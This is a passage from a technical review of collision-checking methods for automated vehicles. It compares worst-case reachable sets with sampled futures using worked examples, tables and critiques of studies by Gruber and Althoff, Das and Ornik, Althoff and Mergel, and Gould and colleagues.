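Gruber and Althoff compute a precise set only where a crude one is not enough. They use three models, ordered from least to most computation. The first limits only the other road user's speed, to $v_{\max}$, so within time $t$ the road user stays inside a square with sides of $2v_{\max}t$, plus the size of its body. The second limits acceleration, and the third also takes the lanes into account. For each time interval, the program first checks whether the square overlaps the ego vehicle's occupancy. If so, it intersects the square with the next model's set and checks again. A car with a top speed of 84 km/h travels at most 40 m in 1.7 s, so the square is enough to rule out a collision in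 that time if the car starts 100 m from the ego vehicle's planned path.

The program also reuses sets from the previous cycle. Suppose that 0.1 s ago it predicted where a car could be 1.0 to 1.1 s later. That set now applies to the interval from 0.9 to 1.0 s ahead and is still valid, for the same reason that an old fallback is. With a horizon of 17 intervals, only the last needs a new set. If the car has broken a rule since the prediction, the program discards the old sets and starts again. If time is left at the end of a cycle, it applies the remaining models to shrink the sets for later reuse.

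An algorithm of this kind is called an anytime algorithm because it produces a usable result early and improves it while time remains. Gruber and Althoff compared it with computing all three models for every interval. At a junction with three other vehicles, it was 7.9 times as fast. Two of the vehicles needed only the square, which made their checks about 30 times as fast, but the third needed all three models. For a lane change on a motorway with two other vehicles, the algorithm was 47.4 times as fast, and the check took 3 ms.

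Both figures hold only if the program stops as soon as the plan passes. An unsafe plan never passes, so the program must use all three models and run extra collision checks. The method therefore shortens the average cycle more than the longest one. Gruber and Althoff expect it to be most useful in complex traffic, but they tested it with no more than three other vehicles.

They also argue that sampling cannot be shortened in this way. A program that is short of time can simulate fewer futures or skip some road users, but then it ignores motions that could lead to a collision. A coarse set instead includes too many motions. Yun and colleagues' planner can save time by using three refinement steps, which take 37 ms, instead of ten. This moved the end of the eight-second trajectory by 0.36 m on average, or by 2.53 m if the program stopped a ten-step schedule after three steps, with no guarantee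 that the shift was away from danger.

### Work before the drive and faster hardware

The collision game and REFINE do most of their computation before the drive. Gould and colleagues needed more than 38 hours to solve the game for a three-variable model and more than 115 hours for a six-variable one.

During the drive, a graphics processor can handle many candidate plans, road users or simulated futures in parallel. Gould and colleagues' planner propagates boxes for 1,024 candidate plans over 30 time steps, nearly 60 times a second. The steps within each plan must be computed in order, so a longer horizon takes longer even with more processors. The graphics card was in a desktop computer that controlled a palm-sized car by radio, whereas a full-size vehicle would have to carry and power the card.

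According to *MAVEN-T*, its small predictor uses 287 mJ per prediction on an Orin computer set to 15 W, and the diffusion-based C2F-TP uses 1,031 mJ. At ten predictions a second, they would draw 2.9 W and 10.3 W, so C2F-TP would need more than two thirds of the computer's power. *MAVEN-T* trains the small network to imitate one with six times as many parameters, and its accuracy is within 2.3% of the larger network's.

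Learned predictors can also run faster by using fewer steps or less precise arithmetic. *Diffusion^2* (2025) reports that a different sampling method with far fewer steps cut a trajectory predictor's running time from 412 to 75 ms. The 93 ms planner on the test vehicle stores some of its numbers in eight bits. Lower precision is harder to use with reachable sets, because the program would have to bound the larger rounding errors.

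### One direction at a time

A planner may not need the whole reachable set. To find out whether another vehicle could hit the ego vehicle, it may be enough to know how far that vehicle can move towards it. Das and Ornik compute this distance for a vehicle whose model is uncertain. If the matrices $A$ and $B$ were known, the vehicle's furthest reach in direction $d$ at the end of the horizon $T$ would be

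$$h_d(A,B) = \rho_{X_0}\big(e^{A^\top T}d\big) + \int_0^T \rho_U\big(B^\top e^{A^\top(T-t)}d\big)\,dt,$$

where $\rho$ is the support function. The first term comes from the starting states and the second from the driver's inputs. The planner needs the largest value over all allowed $A$ and $B$, which is hard to find exactly. Das and Ornik approximate it in three steps:

1. Choose the $A$ that makes the first term largest, ignoring the second. The program tries a fine grid of possible model errors and refines the best result.
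2. Keep this $A$ and choose the $B$ that makes the second term largest. The maximum is always at a corner of the set of allowed matrices, so with two sources of error there are only four candidates.
3. Compute the reachable set of this single model with CORA.

The first two steps of the shortcut take 0.037 s and the third takes 0.118 s, for a total of about 0.154 s per direction. Enclosing the sets of all allowed models takes 0.457 s, but the result can be used for any direction. The shortcut must be rerun for each direction, so it takes 0.31 s for two directions and 0.46 s for three, which is slightly longer than computing the full enclosure.

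The test vehicle was a small one with a wheelbase of 42 cm, travelling at 1.35 m/s. Its reach after 1.65 s was:

| Direction | Full over-approximation | Selected model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.564 m | 3.484 m | 2.2% |
| 30° | 4.243 m | 4.167 m | 1.8% |
| 60° | 4.458 m | 4.414 m | 1.0% |
| 90° | 3.478 m | 3.478 m | 0.0% |
| 120° | 1.805 m | 1.718 m | 4.8% |

The true maximum in each row lies between the two values, because the selected model is one of the allowed models and the full set encloses them all. Part of the gap between the values may therefore come from overestimation in the full set.

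Even so, the method gives up the guarantee. The first step ignores that the choice of $A$ also affects how strongly the driver's inputs move the vehicle, so another allowed model may reach further. The best choice would still bound the vehicle's motion only in direction $d$. In other directions, the selected model's set can be much smaller than the full one, as Das and Ornik acknowledge. A margin of 5% would cover the five directions in the table, but nobody has shown that it is enough at other speeds or steering angles.

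Das and Ornik also tested the method in a simulation in which the ego vehicle crossed a 14 by 9 m area at 1.05 m/s while two other vehicles followed routes unknown to it. Every 0.4 s, the ego vehicle computed a set for each vehicle within 5.3 m, using the direction from that vehicle to the ego vehicle. It enlarged the sets by 28 cm and searched for the shortest path to its goal that avoided them. After two detours, it had a clear route to the goal.

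Predicting both vehicles with the shortcut takes about 0.31 s, which fits into the 0.4 s between updates. Computing two full sets would take 0.91 s. With a third vehicle nearby, the shortcut would take 0.46 s, which is also too long unless the program handles the vehicles in parallel. Full sets would take more than 0.4 s even in parallel.

In the simulation, the planner treats each set as an obstacle with a definite shape and drives around it, but the set is only meant to be accurate on the side facing the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle can therefore pass close to a side where the set is too small, at least until the next update. Keeping the ego vehicle behind a straight line at the computed distance would use only the reliable part of the result, though it would block more of the area. The prediction also assumes that the other driver's acceleration stays within 0.48 m/s² of its current estimate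 and the steering angle within 6°, so it does not cover an emergency stop. Das and Ornik describe a single run and did not repeat it with full sets, so the test shows that the method is fast enough for two slow vehicles but not how often the missing parts of the sets would matter.

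## What samples miss and what sets exaggerate

Reachable sets and samples of simulated futures can give very different results even when both start from the same limits. A reachable set contains every future the limits allow, including some that almost never happen, while a sample contains mostly typical futures and may leave out one that ends in a crash.

### The same car, sampled and bounded

Take the car at 20 m/s again, with an acceleration limit of 8 m/s² in either direction, and look two seconds ahead. At constant speed it travels 40 m, and its reachable set extends 16 m to either side of that point. Now simulate 1,000 futures instead. In each one, the program draws ten independent accelerations, with every value between −8 and 8 m/s² equally likely, and holds each for 0.2 seconds. An early acceleration counts for more than a late one because it changes the speed for the rest of the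 time. The deviation from the constant-speed position is

$$\Delta = 0.38a_1 + 0.34a_2 + 0.30a_3 + \dots + 0.02a_{10}.$$

The coefficients add up to 2, so ten accelerations of 8 m/s² give the full 16 m. Each acceleration has a standard deviation of $8/\sqrt{3} \approx 4.6$ m/s², so the standard deviation of the end position is

$$\sigma = \frac{8}{\sqrt{3}}\sqrt{0.38^2 + 0.34^2 + \dots + 0.02^2} \approx 3.4 \text{ m}.$$

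The farthest of 1,000 sampled futures typically ends 10 to 11 m from the position reached at constant speed. Only about one future in 27 billion ends within a metre of the front end of the reachable set.

The samples stay near the middle because independent accelerations mostly cancel out, and they cancel more strongly the more often the program draws a new one:

| Accelerations per future | Standard deviation | Farthest of 1,000 futures | Edge of the reachable set |
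|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 m | 16 m | 16 m |
| 10 | 3.4 m | 10 to 11 m | 16 m |
| 100 | 1.1 m | About 3.6 m | 16 m |

The limits are the same in every row, but finer steps make the other driver seem far more predictable.

Suppose the ego vehicle follows this car at the same speed with a gap of 12 m, and plans to hold its speed for two seconds. They will collide if the car falls more than 12 m behind its constant-speed position. With ten accelerations per future, about one future in 49,000 ends this way, so a batch of 1,000 contains no collision 98% of the time. But a real driver who brakes hard usually keeps braking, which closes the gap by up to 16 m. The planner should use the set to check whether the plan could end in a crash.

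The set is much less useful for choosing between plans. It extends 16 m whether hard braking is likely or very rare, so it gives no reason to prefer the lane with the calmer driver. The planner needs probabilities for that, and samples provide them if the driver model is realistic. The ego vehicle also doesn't have to keep a 16 m gap just because the set extends that far. If both cars brake equally well, a plan to hold speed for half a second and then brake fully passes the set-based check at a gap of 12 m, with 2 m to spare. It therefore makes sense to use samples to choose how to drive and a set to check that a safe escape maneuver exists.

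### The chance of missing a rare event

If a future has probability $p$, the chance that none of $N$ independent samples contains it is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

With 1,024 samples and a probability of 0.001, this is 36%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600 samples.

Drawing new samples in every planning cycle helps the planner discover the event eventually, but it also gives a bad plan several chances to be accepted. Suppose the planner rejects any plan that collides in at least one sampled future. If a plan collides in one future in 1,000 and the planner proposes it in three successive cycles, there is a 74% chance that the planner will accept it at least once. A planner can reduce this problem by keeping the dangerous futures it has found and testing new plans against them too.

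For a collision warning, occasional misses may be tolerable. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) calculated how many samples such a system needs and found Monte Carlo simulation highly competitive unless the result is needed within milliseconds. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses reachable sets to monitor a one-tenth-scale racing car. It cites earlier work for the claim that these sets provide "completeness or coverage that a finite number of simulations cannot deliver". The sets cover only what lies within the assumed limits, whereas samples drawn from an untruncated normal distribution occasionally fall outside them.

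Sampling can also find extremes if the program searches for them. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) uses adversarial sampling, which shifts the sampled inputs so that the results spread further outwards. On the straight road, raising any of the ten accelerations moves the car forward, so this search would soon reach full acceleration and the 16 m edge. The shifted samples approximate a reachable set, but the number that land in a region no longer indicates how likely the car is to end up there.

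### Possible but very unlikely

Reachable sets based on physical limits can make almost everything look dangerous. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses sets to decide which detected objects could collide with the ego vehicle. With an acceleration limit of 10 m/s², the sets would flag nearly every object, so the method uses limits typical of everyday driving. It also offers a tighter test that predicts a single footprint for each vehicle, which flags fewer objects but can miss collisions that depend on a later manoeuvre.

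Several road users make the exaggeration worse, because the planner has to avoid all their sets at once. Suppose each of four nearby drivers has a 1% chance of making an extreme manoeuvre in the next few seconds. If they act independently, the chance that all four do so is one in 100 million, but a single fixed path must still be safe in that case. Samples of the whole scene would almost never include it. However, drivers often have the same reason to act. If a ladder falls off a lorry, all four may brake together, and a sampler that draws each driver's behaviour separately will give that outcome almost no probability.

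Wang and colleagues point out that forward reachable sets also lead to excessive caution because they don't account for how road users react to one another. Short horizons and frequent updates limit this effect.

### Cells or random futures

Althoff and Mergel compared Monte Carlo simulation with a Markov chain abstraction, which tracks how probability moves between cells of positions and speeds. The comparison shows when propagating a whole distribution is better than sampling individual futures from it, though neither method computes a worst-case reachable set.

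Both methods used the same vehicle model. A car follows a path along its lane and accelerates or brakes at up to 7 m/s², but its limited engine power reduces its maximum acceleration above 7.3 m/s. Its sideways position is distributed independently of its motion along the lane. The model's acceleration limit roughly matched a detailed simulation of an Audi Q7.

Before the drive, the program simulates many short trips from each cell for each range of accelerations. The share of trips that end in another cell becomes the probability of moving there. During the drive, the program only has to multiply matrices:

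$$p(t_{k+1}) = \Gamma\,\Phi\,p(t_k).$$

The vector $p$ holds the probability of every combination of cell and acceleration range. The matrix $\Phi$ moves the car to its next cell, and $\Gamma$ then changes the driver's acceleration. Most entries of these matrices are zero, so the program can skip them. To save more time, it also discards tiny probabilities after each step and rescales the rest, but the prediction then no longer covers every possible motion.

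In each test, both methods took their accelerations from the same behaviour model and held each one for half a second, so any difference in the results came from the calculation and not from different assumptions about drivers.

In the first test, each method predicted where a car would be after five seconds if it started somewhere within a 6 m stretch at 15 to 17 m/s. Ten million simulations served as the reference. The table shows the share of probability that each method put in the wrong cells along the road, calculated from the researchers' distance measure. The simulation figures in the table are means of 100 repetitions.

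| Method | Coarse cells (5 m and 2 m/s) | Fine cells (1.25 m and 0.5 m/s) | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 10.9% | 1.4% | 0.03 s coarse, 0.42 s fine |
| 10,000 simulations | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.58 s with a formula, 3.44 s step by step |

The Markov chain predicted occupancy better than simulation only with fine cells. With coarse cells, it was much faster than simulation but about eight times less accurate. Cell size affects the two methods in opposite ways because their errors have different causes.

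The Markov chain method spreads probability evenly within each cell. If a car might have entered the first metre of a 5 m cell, the program treats it as equally likely to be anywhere in that cell, up to 4 m further on. This error recurs in each of the ten time steps and flattens the distribution. It is the probabilistic counterpart of the wrapping effect, and smaller cells reduce it. Simulation has no such bias, but smaller cells increase its random error because fewer simulated futures fall in each one.

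For the collision probability, the Markov chain has to combine the distributions of both cars. The program considers pairs of cells, one for each car, and adds up

$$P_{\text{col}} = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, p_i^{\text{ego}}\, p_j^{\text{other}},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the chance that the two bodies overlap if the cars are somewhere in cells $i$ and $j$. It looks up these chances in a table computed beforehand. The flattening of the distribution now affects the result directly, because it moves some probability into or out of the area where the cars would touch. Monte Carlo simulation skips this step and checks each future for an overlap. With fine cells, the Markov chain needed 0.92 s to cover whole time intervals, nearly three times as long as 1,000 simulations, and it was still less accurate.

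A hundred simulations were enough for a good estimate partly because the ego vehicle closed in on a slower car without braking, which made a collision fairly likely. If the true probability had been 0.001, a set of 100 simulations would have contained no collisions about 90% of the time. The Markov chain does not miss rare collisions by chance in this way, and it always gives the same result for the same situation, which makes faults easier to reproduce.

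Earlier versions of the Markov chain used reachability analysis to calculate the transitions. Every cell that a car could enter received some probability, so a collision probability of zero proved that no collision was possible. Althoff and Mergel gave up this property because simulated transitions were more accurate. They pointed out that reachable sets computed separately can still provide the proof. They added that these sets can also be used to identify vehicles that pose no threat, so that the program calculates probabilities only for the rest.

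### A racing planner that uses both

Gould and colleagues combine samples and sets differently. Their racing planner uses random samples only to search for a good plan, and uses reachable sets to account for the uncertainty.

In each cycle, the planner starts from the previous cycle's best plan and draws many random variations of its steering and acceleration. For each variation, it computes boxes that contain every state the car could reach under bounded disturbances. These disturbances affect the car's sideways speed and turning motion, which are hard to estimate when the tyres slip. The planner discards every candidate whose boxes might leave the track, and the car drives the first part of the best remaining one.

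The researchers compared this planner with a version that simulated each candidate only once, without disturbances. Each planner had to complete three laps in simulation from 30 starting states, with nine settings of its priorities and two types of disturbance, which makes 540 runs:

| Result | Without reachable sets | With reachable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 44 | 504 |
| Crashed | 141 | 26 |
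| Neither, so presumably stalled | 355 | 10 |
| Mean lap time in finished runs | 5.97 s | 5.52 s |

The simulation ended a run early if the car crashed or made no progress for ten seconds. Most failures without the sets were therefore stalls, which the crash count leaves out.

The planner without sets finished 44 runs, all under the one setting of nine that kept the car closest to the racing line and had the lowest speed setting. That was 73% of the 60 runs under that setting, and it finished none under the others. The planner with sets finished at least 89% of runs at every speed setting and at least 92% at every setting for staying near the racing line. It also did almost equally well under both types of disturbance, finishing 257 of 270 runs when they were random and 247 of 270 when they were adversarial. A large part of its advantage is therefore that it depends much less on careful tuning.

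### The 99% figure

Gould and colleagues report that the sets reduced crashes by more than 99%, but the raw counts fell from 141 with the other planner to 26 with the sets, a reduction of 82%. The higher figure leaves out 25 crashes in which the car started very close to the edge of the track and the planner never found a safe candidate, which leaves one crash with the sets. The published percentage also seems to subtract 25 crashes from the other planner's total, since a drop from 116 crashes to one is a reduction of 99.1%.

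Excluding starts from which no planner could escape is reasonable, but the evidence that these were such starts is indirect. The planner tests only a finite number of controls, and its boxes overstate the effect of disturbances, so it can miss a safe plan that exists. If one candidate in 1,000 could be proved safe, a batch of 1,024 would contain none of them 36% of the time. Missing them in every cycle until the crash is less likely, which supports the researchers' explanation. Each starting state appeared in only 18 runs, so the 25 crashes came from at least two different starts. A much larger search from those few states would help settle whether escape was possible.

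The researchers suspect that the remaining crash happened because the planner lacks recursive feasibility. They suggest adding a backup policy for cycles in which the planner finds no safe candidate.

### Compared with a precomputed game

In a second comparison, Gould and colleagues tested the box-based planner against DualGuard, a 2025 planner that also samples its own controls but filters them with a precomputed Hamilton–Jacobi table. They repeated DualGuard's published racing experiment with a simple car model with three state variables. Neither planner collided. The box-based planner averaged 0.98 m/s, 6% slower than DualGuard's published 1.04 m/s.

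DualGuard was faster because its table can correct a dangerous control during the simulation, as well as accept or reject a candidate, so more of the candidates remain useful. Precomputing the table took more than 38 hours, and it takes up 719 MB.

For the six-variable car, the computation had to use a coarser grid and still took more than 115 hours. With the resulting table, the Hamilton–Jacobi planner crashed before finishing three laps, because interpolating between the widely spaced grid points was too imprecise. A method with a stronger theoretical guarantee was therefore less safe in practice once its grid became too coarse. A finer grid or a different model might have worked, so this result does not show that the method fails for every car with six state variables.

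In the hardware test, cameras around the track measured the position of the palm-sized car very precisely. The car completed more than 35 laps in a row without a collision, which is a little over three minutes of driving at the simulated lap times. The test shows that the assumed disturbances were adequate on that track.

### What the racing study leaves open

The planner without sets ignored disturbances, so the results show that allowing for disturbances is much better than ignoring them, but not that sets are better than samples. A fairer comparison would use a planner that simulates every candidate several times with different random disturbances and rejects it if any simulation leaves the track. Propagating a box takes about as much computation as two ordinary simulations, so with equal computation this planner could test two disturbances per candidate. That might prevent many of the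 crashes under random disturbances. Adversarial disturbances would probably be harder to handle, because random samples rarely include the worst case, just as random accelerations rarely amount to full braking.

The track also had no other road users, and the planner knew its fixed edges in advance. The reachable sets covered only the effect of disturbances on the ego vehicle over 0.6 seconds, and they stayed small. Another driver's choices create far larger sets, and a planner that has to allow for them might find no safe candidate. Gould and colleagues leave moving surroundings to later work.

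Finally, the program takes some shortcuts that the proof does not cover. It tests only the four corners of a box's position to check whether the box stays on the track, and assumes the rest is safe. On the inside of a bend, the edge of the track can bulge into a box even when all four corners are on the track. The program also checks only at separate time steps, not between them. These shortcuts caused no visible problems in the experiments, but a planner for public roads would need to remove them or add a margin for the errors they can cause.

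### Probable plans with worst-case backups

Other planners use probabilities for the intended trajectory and worst-case sets for the fallback. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) describes one for motorways. Its main plan allows for only part of the uncertainty about other vehicles. A backup plan avoids their worst-case reachable sets, which include possible lane changes to the left and right. The sets exclude the part of the ego vehicle's lane that another driver could enter only by causing a collision. The method calculates the sets only at separate time steps, so the collision check needs an extra margin to cover the motion in between.

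*Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares two planners of this kind, both with a probabilistic main plan. One stores a fail-safe trajectory in advance, and the other uses a different method to respond when someone behaves unexpectedly. The paper compares them in two CommonRoad scenarios, chosen because the other vehicles force the ego vehicle to react. The results can help engineers choose a backup, but they don't show which approach is better by itself, because both planners combine the two approaches.

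Sets can also help a planner choose which futures to include as branches in a plan. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) uses reachability to make this choice. In simulated merges with randomly varied drivers, its method gave a safer and more comfortable ride than another selection method, and took less computation. More than two branches brought hardly any further benefit, so at least for merging, a few well-chosen futures can be more useful than many random ones.

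### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared an ensemble of learned predictors with reachable sets in the same traffic, using the same planner. The closest experiments each omit one side of this comparison. Yang and colleagues tested worst-case and learned sets against constant-velocity predictions on recorded motorway traffic, but did not include a planner that samples futures. Das and Ornik compared their shortcut only with the full reachable set. Zhou and colleagues left out probabilistic planners because their tests did not satisfy the assumptions these planners make about the distribution of the other driver's behaviour. That is a fair reason, but their results cannot show how well a sampler with a good driver model would have done.

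*Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Predictions using Model Predictive Control* (2022) compares three planners at a simulated intersection with two other vehicles. The first avoids a bounded set of possible positions, the second uses a probability distribution, and the third allows for errors in that distribution. The set-based planner was more cautious and violated its safety and speed limits less often. It was also faster to compute because its collision constraints were linear. The probabilistic planner used a given distribution rather than futures from learned predictors, so the result may not carry over to ensembles.

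A fair test would give both planners the same sensor data, computing time and fallback, since Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a second trajectory can matter as much as the prediction. It would also need about 23,000 runs per planner to distinguish a collision rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Yang and colleagues' main test had 33 runs per planner, Zhou and colleagues' had 300 for each horizon, and Gould and colleagues' had 540. Harder scenes, where collisions are more common, would require fewer runs (about 430 per planner to distinguish 5% from 10%), but the result would apply only to scenes of that kind.
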